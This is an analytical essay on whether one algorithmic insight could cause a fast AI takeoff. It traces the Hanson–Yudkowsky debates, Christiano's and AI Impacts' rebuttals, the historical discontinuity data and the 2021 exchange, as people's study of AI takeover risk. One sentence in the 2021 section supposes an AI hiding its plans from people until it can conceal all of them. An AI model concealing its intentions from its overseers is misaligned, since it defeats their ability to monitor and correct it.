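# The "secret sauce" argument that one algorithmic insight could trigger fast AI takeoff

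## What the argument claims, and the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate of 2008 to 2017

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work humans do. People who study its risks disagree about how fast the "takeoff" will be, meaning the transition from AI of modest impact to AI far more capable than humans. Some expect a gradual takeoff, with AI reshaping the economy for years before it overtakes people. Others expect a fast one, in which overwhelmingly powerful AI appears before weaker AI has transformed the world. A very fast takeoff inside a single project is nicknamed "foom".

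One argument for a fast takeoff is that AI researchers still lack a key insight into general intelligence, or a very small number of insights. Proponents think AI will stay weak until researchers find this "secret sauce" and will then become generally intelligent. The wiki article *Secret sauce for intelligence* treats the matter largely as a dispute over whether AI progress is lumpy, meaning that it comes in a few large steps rather than many small ones.

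### Five premises

Proponents seldom lay the argument out in full. A reconstruction needs five premises:

1. General intelligence rests on a few insights, not on a great mass of detail.
2. At least one large insight is still missing.
3. AI systems without that insight are far less useful than systems with it, so getting most of the way there earns little.
4. Compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system) and the other inputs are already plentiful, so the insight pays off at once.
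5. One team finds the insight and keeps its lead.

The premise about a single team determines who benefits. The other four premises would be enough to imply a jump in what AI can do, even if every laboratory made it in the same month.

A secret sauce could exist without causing a jump in capability, so showing that intelligence is simple isn't enough to establish that takeoff would be fast. Suppose researchers work out everything important about intelligence early, but computers are too slow to run the result cheaply. Capability would then grow only as fast as hardware improves. *Secret sauce for intelligence* raises this case, and also the possibility that researchers have already found the sauce.

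Recursive self-improvement is a different route to a fast takeoff, in which AI improves the design of AI and each gain helps produce the next. It requires this feedback loop but no particular insight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist whose views supply much of the reconstruction above, illustrated the loop with a bond. If the owner spends the interest every year, the total received grows linearly, y = mt. If the owner reinvests it, growth is proportional to the accumulated total, dy/dt = my, so the total grows exponentially, y = e^(mt).

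His more vivid example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from layers of graphite and uranium in Chicago in 1942. Once the team had added the fifty-seventh layer and pulled the control rod out far enough, each splitting atom set off on average 1.0006 more, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994 the reaction would have died away. The fifty-seventh layer was made of the same materials as the earlier ones and required no new discovery. An insight might be what carries an AI over such a threshold, and Yudkowsky believed in both mechanisms, but they need separate evidence.

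The "missing gear" is closer to the secret sauce and easier to confuse with it. It is a small final tweak, unimpressive as a discovery, without which the system doesn't work. Yudkowsky compared it to dialling a phone number, which doesn't connect you at all if only 90% of the digits are right. His main opponent, the economist Robin Hanson, accepted that something similar could happen with whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running a model of it on a computer. An almost correct emulation is worthless, but once it is correct it works as well as a person. A missing gear can therefore produce a jump in capability without a major breakthrough.

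### Architecture against content, 2008

Hanson, of George Mason University, and Yudkowsky, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated the question in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. The institute later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected capability to increase both fast, over weeks or hours instead of years, and locally, inside one AI. Hanson agreed that machine intelligence could make the economy grow much faster, but he mainly disputed that the increase would be local.

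Hanson began with the example of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. If a head start on a powerful idea could let a small group get far ahead of everyone else, this group should have come close. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have saved it, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

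Yudkowsky defined an insight as a chunk of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did. He thought AI programmers with such insights into intelligence might pull discontinuously ahead of those without them. Hanson accepted this definition but disagreed about how common such insights are. He guessed that insights follow something like a power law in scope, with many narrow ones and a few broad ones.

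The rest of the debate centred on the contrast between architecture and content. Hanson used "architecture" for the most important and least modular part of a system, and "content" for its many small modular features. In a mind, architecture means the general design principles of its thinking, and content means its specific knowledge and skills. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly deep insight. His main example was the Bayes net, a way to represent which things influence which others and to revise beliefs accordingly. Hanson thought minds improve mostly by gathering more and better content. He called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right mathematical design could produce a human-level mind.

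Hanson also considered a project that finds twenty deep insights, each of which doubles its system's effectiveness and so helps it find the next. Together they would multiply effectiveness by 2^20, or about a million, which Hanson thought was nowhere near enough for one AI to outgrow the rest of the world. In a later post he put the growth required at more than twenty powers of ten, or over sixty doublings. Yudkowsky disagreed with this picture. He expected human programmers to improve the AI for some years until it reached a critical point, after which two to six powers of ten of further improvement would take it to advanced nanotechnology.

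Hanson's calculation also assumes that each insight improves AI as soon as it arrives. Yudkowsky suspected that general AI mostly fails to work until all the parts are in place. If he was right, the insights before the last would bring almost no visible improvement, and counting doublings would miss the jump that came with the last one.

Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement became concrete when they discussed the computer scientist Douglas Lenat's Cyc project. In the early 1980s Lenat had built Eurisko, a program that could modify its own rules of thumb, and Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had made. Eurisko improved itself a little and then stalled. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge, so he started Cyc to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand until the system had enough to read and learn for itself. Hanson found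 this reasonable and argued that anyone who admired Eurisko should take Lenat's conclusion seriously.

Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He proposed a test in which every English name in a program is replaced with a random symbol, to see what the program can still do. A chess computer would play exactly as before, but he argued that Cyc would turn out to know almost nothing about the world, because its statements had meaning only for the people reading them. Hanson answered that scrambling every word a person hears would wreck that person's conversation too, so the test proves less than it seems to. He is right about conversation, but the person could still do things that don't depend on words, such as cooking.

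These posts also state the premise about plentiful compute most clearly. Yudkowsky suspected that one could build a mind roughly as formidable as a human's on a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996. He called this a very rough eyeball estimate with no real numbers behind it. The argument still depends heavily on it, because a small project could not achieve a takeoff overnight with an insight that required a warehouse of new chips.

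### "Chunky and powerful": the Jane Street debate, 2011

In the summer of 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky argued for the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would control a larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had of theirs. He described a small team that adds some deep new insights of its own to the published ones and builds an AI in a basement that can reprogram itself.

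Yudkowsky estimated that this would take about ten insights, more than one and probably fewer than a hundred. He took Judea Pearl's work on causality as his unit, then looked through an encyclopedia of cognitive science and asked how many more discoveries of that size the field seemed to need. He admitted that the estimate was more a sense of the field than a measurement. But a little later, when Hanson said that the basement scenario required a whole series of powerful architectural insights, Yudkowsky replied that it seemed to need only one or two.

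The two figures are compatible if ten insights separate present AI from AGI and only the last one or two separate the winning team from its rivals. But the secret sauce argument then depends heavily on the premise that systems without the final insight are nearly useless, because ten insights that arrive over thirty years and each make AI noticeably better are ordinary progress.

Yudkowsky also argued from biology that the brain's design must be compact. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, most of which he considered junk, and its roughly thirty thousand genes have to specify the whole body. The genome's size limits how complicated the brain's starting design can be, but it is much weaker evidence about how much a brain has to learn afterwards, and Hanson placed most of the value in what is learned.

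A few days after the event, Hanson (2011) stated the dispute in its most useful form in *Debating Yudkowsky*. He wrote that the key issue is how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. He excluded the speed of silicon and the ease of editing code because every competing team would have those. He then listed Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting large insights and answered each.

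One argument was that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests a common core to intelligence. Hanson replied that clever people marrying each other, or some general feature of brain chemistry, could produce this correlation without any special design in the cleverer brains. Another argument was that human reasoning fails in simple and predictable ways, so a better design ought to be within reach. Hanson thought any mind must trade accuracy against speed and use of resources, and he doubted that these errors do people much harm in typical real-life choices.

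Yudkowsky also cited science as a single trick that opened up chemistry, biology and everything else. Hanson thought science depended on a community reaching a certain size, and noted that it required no change to the brain. They disagreed in a similar way about what separates humans from chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky attributed to better brain architecture and Hanson to the accumulation of culture. Hanson's answers don't rule out large insights, but they weaken the evidence Yudkowsky offered for them.

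Hanson's own case began with the finding from innovation research that most of the value comes from many small improvements. He had spent nine years as an AI researcher, and he reported the lore among older researchers that new architectures are nearly always rearrangements of old ones. He added that most successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. He again relied on Lenat, but granted that Cyc still did not learn fast and that Lenat had perhaps sought the wrong content or format.

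Hanson gave more evidence on innovation in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with a group that researches the future of AI. The speed and energy efficiency of the best locomotive rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. Citations to academic papers are not very lumpy either, and their distribution looks much the same in every field. Citations are a weak proxy here, since they reflect how researchers give credit rather than how much a machine improved. Hanson allowed that lumpiness might vary between fields in some more fundamental sense. He also said that his mind could be changed by evidence of big, lumpy innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance, or of important differences in architecture between human and other primate brains.

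The debate rested on a disagreement about what sort of thing intelligence is. Hanson compared a mind to New York City, which is better than other cities because of thousands of little things. A cleverly planned new city in the desert would attract few people. Yudkowsky compared intelligence to a car, a machine with a design and a function, and observed that single teams often do get far ahead on a single technology. The findings on innovation can't settle the disagreement. Individual products sometimes leap ahead, but whole economies, which average over many products, hardly ever do, so applying the findings to AGI requires already knowing whether it is more like a product or an economy.

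The audience favoured Yudkowsky 45 to 40 at the start and Hanson 33 to 32 at the end, when many more people were undecided.

### AlphaGo Zero, 2017

In October 2017 the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a new program for the board game Go, and Hanson and Yudkowsky both used it to reopen their argument. The earlier AlphaGo had used two neural networks, one to suggest good moves and one to judge positions, to guide a search through possible continuations. AlphaGo Zero had a single network, and its designers gave it no hand-made features and no human games to study. It played against itself, used the search to find better moves than the network alone would have chosen, and trained the network to favour those moves. It was superhuman after three days and became the strongest version of AlphaGo up to then.

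In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero supported his side. He wrote that the program had discarded centuries of accumulated Go knowledge, exactly the kind of content Hanson valued, and improved. It also hadn't needed parts from a wide market of specialised firms. The speed impressed him most. In about two years, a better, simpler architecture had taken computer Go from never having come close to beating a professional to being far out of human reach. He noted that this foom-like result had come without self-improvement, which had been the subject of most of his case in the original debate. He added that he had lost money betting against such rapid progress.

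AlphaGo Zero did not change Hanson's mind. He argued that computer science already had many simple, general tools with superhuman performance, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He doubted that simple tools alone would ever be enough for AGI, because software that does a wide range of work combines many of them in complicated ways, and most of the labour goes into managing that complexity. For evidence about AGI, he would look at how complex the most broadly capable systems are, starting with the human brain.

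In a remark quoted in *Secret sauce for intelligence*, he did accept that if one or two insights could create a general AI far beyond earlier systems, and nobody anticipated this, a small team might get ahead and stay ahead long enough to matter. He said the key dispute was about the number and lumpiness of the insights needed.

Hanson has the stronger argument on generality. Go has fixed rules and a perfect simulator, so a program can generate all the experience it needs, which is not possible for running a company or treating a patient. Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo Zero "clearly isn't a general AI". Still, the program showed that a large body of human content can be unnecessary within one domain, and someone who took Hanson's side in 2008 would probably not have expected that so soon.

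### How the predictions looked by 2023

By 2023 several predictions from the debate could be checked. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. The company behind it still had customers, but the leading AI systems did not use its store of hand-written facts and could do far more than it could. Cyc's failure is stronger evidence against entering knowledge by hand than against the importance of content, because language models acquire an enormous amount of content by training on human writing.

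Hanson's prediction about sharing was more accurate than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky had argued that it would be hard to transfer learned knowledge between different AIs, since two systems that each formed their own concept of an apple would in effect be thinking in different languages, so he expected improvements to stay where they were made. Hanson expected AI to converge on standard designs, as other technologies had, and it did, first on neural networks and then largely on one type, the Transformer. Developers came to routinely adapt one another's trained networks, and an improvement to the common design could help almost everyone. Yudkowsky's point still had some merit, because moving knowledge directly between two separately trained language models remained difficult.

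The gap was widest on compute. The deep learning boom is usually dated to 2012, when a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest. It had been trained on graphics chips, which allowed it to be much larger than its predecessors. Spending on compute rose steeply from then on. Someone who trusted the estimate about the 1996 desktop would not have expected this, but Hanson's remark about running old methods more vigorously describes the following decade quite well.

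On other points, it is harder to say who was right. By 2023 a single network of fairly plain design could translate, write code and answer questions about medicine, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture of intelligence than to a collection of specialised tools. But such networks made almost no explicit use of Bayes nets and causal models, which he had offered as examples of deep insight. Whether the networks came from a few large ideas or many small ones depends on how one counts ideas, and neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had given a rule for counting them.

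## The 2018 rebuttals by Christiano and AI Impacts

In February 2018, two detailed replies to the case for fast takeoff appeared a day apart. AI Impacts published a page of arguments and counterarguments, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published an essay called *Takeoff Speeds*. Neither found the secret sauce argument convincing.

### "Takeoff Speeds"

Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year and takes more than two decades to double, and even a slow takeoff would be faster than any global growth on record.

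In a later discussion of the essay, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) quote Christiano's basic argument for a slow takeoff. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, since worse versions are easier to build. That AI would already transform the world, affecting economic growth and military power almost as much as the smarter one would. Everyone agrees that precursors come first, so the dispute is about how much effect they would have.

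Christiano thought his argument had a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He said he would be fairly persuaded of a fast takeoff if the arguments for it were anywhere near as strong as the arguments for expecting nuclear weapons to cause a jump.

Christiano answered the secret sauce argument only briefly. He thought such breakthroughs were historically uncommon, and he saw no reason to expect AGI to depend on one more than other technologies had. Past applications of AI, which he considered the closest analogies to AGI, had depended relatively little on key insights. He asked proponents to name the historical examples they found most convincing so that people could discuss their implications for AI.

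Christiano still expected an intelligence explosion and rejected only a jump with no gradual lead-up. He thought AI that was mediocre at improving AI would come before AI that was great at it, so the feedback would build up over time. In 2021 he sketched a case in which AI doubles the speed of the whole field, doubles it again six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to only a year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 12 months), so his "slow" takeoff could end very fast.

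### The "one algorithm" argument

Christiano's reply relies on jumps being rare, and AI Impacts had been investigating how rare they are. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above its past trend. Its size is the number of years the old trend would have needed to produce the same gain. For example, the ratings of the best chess programs jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of earlier progress.

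AI Impacts found that single advances worth more than about ten years of progress were rare. It excluded cases where a measure rises from zero, because every new product does this for some measure, as the first Xootr scooter did for the number of Xootr scooters.

AI Impacts then asked whether AGI might be an exception. Its "one algorithm" argument is the same as the secret sauce argument. People may discover a simple technology in very few steps, perhaps one, and if the technology is also valuable, each step could bring huge progress. AI Impacts listed some reasons to suspect that intelligence is simple. It evolved relatively quickly, and the mental moves needed for Go might be nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires. Deep learning might already be the algorithm, and what remains might be mostly adding hardware.

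AI Impacts replied that society has invented many simple things and few of them caused jumps. Even if simple inventions are unusually likely to cause jumps, the chance that any one of them will still looks low. A proponent could answer that this is a poor comparison, because hardly any simple invention applies to as many tasks as intelligence does. But that only addresses how valuable the insight would be, and the secret sauce argument also depends on the insight arriving all at once.

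AI Impacts said it would find the argument compelling if intelligence turned out to be unusually simple even compared with other innovations, and if very simple innovations turned out to tend to cause discontinuities that earlier searches had missed. It also said it would expect more jumps in AI progress if there had been a substantial one recently on a measure that researchers were already trying to improve.

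### What the historical study found

AI Impacts' evidence on past technology was still incomplete in 2018. It finished most of the work in 2020, and *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a page it had started in 2015, gives the full results. The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. They found historical data on relevant measures and compared each new data point with the earlier trend. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If an invention takes it to 800, the gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

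AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities, caused by 63 events, in which progress jumped more than ten years ahead of the previous rate. Many of these came from noisy or sparse data. Ten events produced a jump of more than a century that the researchers judged a clear break from the trend. Because they had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, the frequency they found is something like an upper bound for technology in general.

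Grace (2020) reported in *Discontinuous progress in history* that discontinuities were more common than she had previously thought, "though still not that common". The average trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a clear jump of over a century's worth of progress, but such jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress. These findings support Christiano less strongly than the "extremely low" base rate AI Impacts described in 2018.

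The ten events had quite different causes, and most don't look like the discovery of a secret sauce. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer believed a ship that large was worth building. It ran at a loss for years. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. Aeroplanes had already been getting faster, but their speed didn't count towards the Atlantic record until their range reached about 1,600 miles.

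Nuclear weapons are a better match. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace noted that they used a newly discovered physical phenomenon and needed a critical mass to work at all. By the time physicists understood that they were possible, it was also already well worth trying to develop them on a huge scale. Still, it isn't clear that nuclear weapons made explosive power cheaper.

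Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, are another example from basic science. Physicists had thought the leading theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers made the surprising discovery of a new kind of superconductor that worked at around that temperature. The large jump came a year later, when a related material worked above 90 kelvin. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, suggested that new technologies follow a similar pattern, in which the first versions almost always have very little practical value and then improve very quickly. He had not rigorously checked how widely this holds.

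Trends in a single product feature, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. The six trends that roughly tracked how well a product did its main job contained no jump equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. If the usefulness of AI resembles those six, a large jump is less likely than the overall figures suggest, though six trends is a small sample.

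The study's two AI trends were chess ratings and the error rate in the image-recognition contest that AlexNet won, and neither contained a jump of ten years. The contest had only two years of data before AlexNet's win. Grace left open whether insights cause more jumps than steady work on known methods, which is the question that matters most for the secret sauce argument.

### Humans and chimpanzees

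The strongest evidence for a secret sauce comes from human evolution, the only process known to have produced general intelligence. Humans and chimpanzees diverged only a few million years ago, and their brains have much in common, yet only humans build anything like a nuclear power plant. Natural selection could add only a limited number of genes in that time, so a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like design seems to have produced many new abilities at once. AI researchers might find a similar change. If AI just short of it were as useless for most work as a chimpanzee, takeoff would probably be fast.

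Hanson's explanation was culture. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, he argued that language made human culture more precise and portable, and that free hands and wider ranges gave people more use for it. Culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support to accumulate. He later told AI Impacts that research on human uniqueness points to several modest improvements in the brain, not a clear difference in architecture.

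Culture might have a threshold because small improvements in memory or attention can make it much more useful. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill lasts for about 1/(1 − p) links in the chain of teaching, which is 10 links at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Hanson's explanation doesn't require a great insight in brain design, but it still involves a jump, and AI could conceivably have a threshold of its own.

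Quintin Pope later gave a reason to doubt that AI would face the same threshold. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he argued that the human jump had causes specific to evolution. Animals pass on their genes but almost nothing they have learned. Culture largely removed that bottleneck for humans. AI developers never had it, because they can copy a trained system and train new ones on existing human writing.

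Christiano answered that chimpanzees did not evolve under strong pressure to do science, design technology or accumulate culture. Evolution does not select for skills that will matter only to distant descendants, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge. He argued that progress is usually continuous on whatever a process is optimising, but can be extremely rapid on everything else. Chimpanzees are nearly useless to an employer because they were never selected for usefulness. AI developers do select for it, so an AI with roughly a chimpanzee's level of ability would be far more useful than a chimpanzee. Christiano thought such an AI would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage in the world of 2018.

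Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined this answer in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He put a 50% chance on simple changes making chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. Christiano's account fits best if culture would have been useful to other species but evolution never selected for it. Ngo put a 45% chance on this being the main reason they lack advanced culture. He put 40% on the main reason being that culture isn't very useful without other near-human abilities, and 15% on it being that culture is too complex for them to acquire. In either of those two cases, the jump would come from how intelligence itself works, and AI might make a similar jump. Ngo described these numbers as very rough.

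Ngo also doubted that AI developers would keep pursuing every simple change that made their systems much more useful, and gave this a 30% chance. The field had dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. He suspected that nobody who had only seen chimpanzees would have predicted how much cultural learning could do for them.

Such an oversight matters more if insights and compute are complements, meaning that an insight is worth more when there is more compute. In that case, the longer developers overlook the insight while compute grows, the bigger the jump when they find it. Ngo guessed that insights and compute had become complements in AI as researchers relied less on domain-specific knowledge. If compute can instead substitute for insight, its steady growth should smooth progress.

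Developers could overlook something important, but this doesn't fully answer Christiano, whose argument doesn't require them to search more cleverly than evolution did. Even a clumsy process that keeps the most useful systems will tend to produce useful intermediate systems, if such systems are possible. Ngo also acknowledged that people can fill in for the abilities an AI lacks, which makes its economic value grow more smoothly than an animal's fitness would. He updated only slightly towards very fast takeoff.

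Yudkowsky replied to Christiano in 2021 that the human case is evidence about which designs are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. He argued that a small change to a brain evolved for a chimpanzee's problems produced one that generalised far more widely: "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side". People evolved to chip handaxes and outwit one another, he said, and nearly the same brains could do nuclear engineering with the help of inventions such as writing and science, which needed no new brain design.

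He conceded that optimising for generality should change the path somewhat. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce their errors, could already cover wide domains by learning what he considered shallow patterns. But he saw no reason to assume this route would transform the economy before someone found the deeper kind of generality.

The replies don't refute Yudkowsky's point that a modest design change can produce very wide generality, at least in a brain that already has good perception, memory and social skills. The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is much weaker evidence that AI just short of such a change would be useless, because we can infer little from chimpanzees about what a system of similar ability could do if people had built it to be useful. The comparison also doesn't show that developers would find the change late, when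 a large surplus of compute was already available. And the human jump wasn't sudden by the standards of this debate, since people with essentially modern brains lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed.

### Universality thresholds

Someone who accepts all this might still expect a jump when AI becomes "universal", meaning able to keep learning on its own and, given enough time, reach any level of ability. They might picture early AI as a person with a handicap that slowly shrinks. When the handicap disappears, the AI would cross the threshold with nearly all its other abilities already at a human level, and takeoff would begin.

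Christiano thought this picture was wrong because developers choose what to build. If universality is very helpful, they will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it early, so the first universal AIs will be weak. He suspected that researchers in 2018 could already have built universal AIs but hadn't tried because the results would have been extremely slow. A threshold would cause a large jump only if, as the secret sauce argument claims, universality depended on a missing ingredient that no amount of spending or effort could replace.

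Yudkowsky called it "very plausibly true" that the first universal AIs would be weaker than humans, but he did not accept that this would make takeoff slow. A project with an exciting result might quickly give its system 100 times as much compute, and the stronger version would not necessarily take years to become dangerous. The first universal AI might also start with abilities that early humans lacked, such as writing code, calculating precisely and reading its own program. Reaching universality early therefore makes the threshold less dramatic, but how fast AI improves afterwards depends largely on how much more compute its developers can add and how soon.

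## The 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano

In September 2021 Yudkowsky posted his objections to *Takeoff Speeds*, section by section, in an online chat. Christiano joined him the same evening, and several other researchers took part over the following weeks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the transcripts late that year.

### Nineteen insights out of twenty

Yudkowsky accepted that AGI would have precursors, but he rejected Christiano's inference that a slightly worse AI would have an almost equally large effect on the world. He argued that a precursor might contain 19 of the 20 critical insights without having 95% of the later system's ability.

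The arithmetic depends on how the insights combine. If each adds an equal share, 19 of the 20 give 95% of the usefulness. If the system works only when all 20 are present, 19 give almost nothing, and the last one seems to supply all the usefulness. If each insight doubles a system's usefulness, a system with 19 is half as useful as one with 20, and if each multiplies it by ten, a tenth as useful. The secret sauce argument holds only if the last insight is close to all-or-nothing. Christiano's argument doesn't require the full 95%, because an AI half as useful as AGI would still transform the economy.

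Yudkowsky saw a second gap, between AI's ability and its impact. Regulators might keep capable AI out of most industries, and an AI that could hide only 95% of its plans would have good reason not to act until it could hide all of them. Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, while going from 66 to 200 changes everything, even though the rate of progress is the same. A sudden change of this kind doesn't require a missing insight, so it isn't evidence for a secret sauce.

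Christiano replied that his claim was about what a precursor could do, and that he had no strong view about what share of the technology it would contain. He argued that if some AI could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, an AI that could do it in a month would have existed years earlier and already started the takeoff. He guessed that the time required might halve every year. At that pace, going from two years to two hours would take about 13 halvings, which would leave more than a decade of warning, though less if AI was speeding up the research.

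Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggested that the two disagreed about how the time to takeoff would fall as AI improved. Very weak AI can't improve itself at all, so its time to takeoff is infinite. Yudkowsky seemed to expect that time to drop from infinity to something quite short, as it would with a secret sauce, while Christiano expected it to drop to something enormously long and then shrink steadily.

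### The historical examples

Christiano had asked for examples of past breakthroughs that worked like a secret sauce. Besides humans and chimpanzees, Yudkowsky named fission weapons, the Wright brothers, AlphaGo, DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 and the Transformer. Elsewhere he added Bitcoin.

AlphaGo is the example with the best numbers. Yudkowsky said it contained very little innovation compared with earlier AI and still broke the trend in Go. Christiano estimated by how much. Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. By DeepMind's figures, AlphaGo Zero was rated about 3,200 points above a leading program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, so AlphaGo Zero was 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano lowered this to about ten years to account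 for extra hardware and for the way self-play exaggerates rating differences. His estimate at the start of the conversation had been five or six years, and he conceded that ten was a lot bigger.

AlphaGo was a real jump, about the size that AI Impacts counts as a discontinuity. But its history doesn't fit an all-or-nothing view of algorithmic insight. The Go programs of 2012 already played like strong amateurs, and AlphaGo improved a great deal between its first win against a professional and AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind also used a large team and far more compute on a problem that mostly individual programmers had worked on before. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* (2021), the researcher Carl Shulman said that the earlier trend and DeepMind's spending were a big part of why he had bet on AlphaGo to beat the champion Lee Sedol.

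The Wright brothers come closer to Yudkowsky's picture. Their rivals had wings and engines, but no slightly worse aeroplane was already making controlled powered flights at a fifth of the speed. The brothers saw that control would be the hard part, so they tested wings in a wind tunnel and practised by flying a glider on ropes like a kite. The Flyer first flew in 1903. It was a real jump in ability, but it stayed in the air for less than a minute at a time and had almost no practical use. Aeroplanes had a large effect on the world only years later. Christiano answered that someone had to make the Flyer much better before it mattered, and by then aviation was becoming an industry.

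Bitcoin followed a similar course. Yudkowsky pointed out that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. But Bitcoin was nearly worthless when it appeared and took years to become valuable.

AlphaFold 2 mattered much sooner because it was good enough to start replacing laboratory methods of finding a protein's shape, which the first AlphaFold was not. Christiano guessed that its value was small, which now looks wrong, since two of its developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. But Yudkowsky himself attributed its success to DeepMind's skill at combining many ideas, so it is poor evidence for one decisive insight. Christiano thought the gain from the Transformer was significant but not huge compared with the gain from making models larger.

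The remaining example is fission weapons, where the physics is all-or-nothing and the impact was immediate. Christiano called them the outer limit of what seemed plausible for AI. He thought it was no coincidence that they came from a country with about 35% of the world's munitions spending, after a project that cost tens of billions in today's dollars. Shulman thought the big gains in military power per dollar came only with the hydrogen bomb and the decade after it. Yudkowsky objected that someone can make almost any jump look like business as usual by choosing the right denominator. He has a point, but a small team in a basement still could not have built the bomb.

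One reader of the transcripts took a wider sample, skimming the histories of 50 technologies, and judged that 12 plausibly contained a big discontinuity. Other readers disputed several of the entries. They also noted that a jump somewhere in a technology's history is much more likely than a jump at one particular moment, such as the arrival of AGI.

### Crowded fields

Christiano explained these cases by saying that it generally takes a lot of work to make something valuable, and that more people work on something when the reward is larger. He concluded that big jumps happen mostly in small fields where nobody has yet made the easy improvements. He expected AI to be an enormous industry by the time it could transform the world, so small ideas with huge effects should be rare by then.

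Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might start working only once somebody told its builders about batch normalisation, a trick that makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to individual projects, but said it doesn't happen to the best systems because their builders already know the tricks. He also thought new ideas in deep learning were increasingly worth about as much as making a model modestly larger.

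Christiano expected the first version of a technology to arrive somewhat before it became a really big deal. His example was Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI had just released. He thought it was not yet useful, and guessed that income from it would start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Starting in 2021, that would mean less than $160 million in 2025. A weak version did come first, as he expected, but income from AI coding tools grew far faster than he guessed. By the end of 2025, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code were each earning at a rate of about $1 billion a year.

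Yudkowsky's best reply was that the argument depends on how broadly one defines a field. Companies were spending billions on better software when a medium-sized team built AlphaGo, but hardly anyone else was trying to build a similar system. He argued that trillions might likewise go into AI while the approach that leads to AGI gets little of the money, so that somebody spends $1 billion on it before anyone else has spent $100 million. Christiano thought this scenario described people not working on the problem, rather than someone having a cleverer idea. That seems right, but the result could still be a jump. Total spending on AI is good evidence that methods already in use will improve smoothly, but much weaker evidence about a method that few people are trying.

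### Valuable secrets

Yudkowsky borrowed the term "secret" from the investor Peter Thiel, who uses it for something important that people could find out but few have. He thought *Takeoff Speeds* described a world without secrets, in which every profitable path to AGI already has investors. He argued that real institutions are not that alert, because if they were, factories for mRNA vaccines would have been ready before Covid-19.

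Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, tried to explain Christiano's view using the Wright brothers. In Bensinger's version, nearly everyone knew where the opportunity was and that it wouldn't make them rich. On this view, secrets exist, but they last only where the reward for finding them is small.

Bensinger doubted that people could learn much about AGI from the history of technology. Suppose an alien tells someone in 1800 that entirely new physics will allow bombs that destroy cities. The physics determines how powerful the bombs are and whether a lone inventor could build one, and the history of steam engines hardly helps predict either. Similarly, facts about intelligence determine how hard AGI is to build and how much the first one can do.

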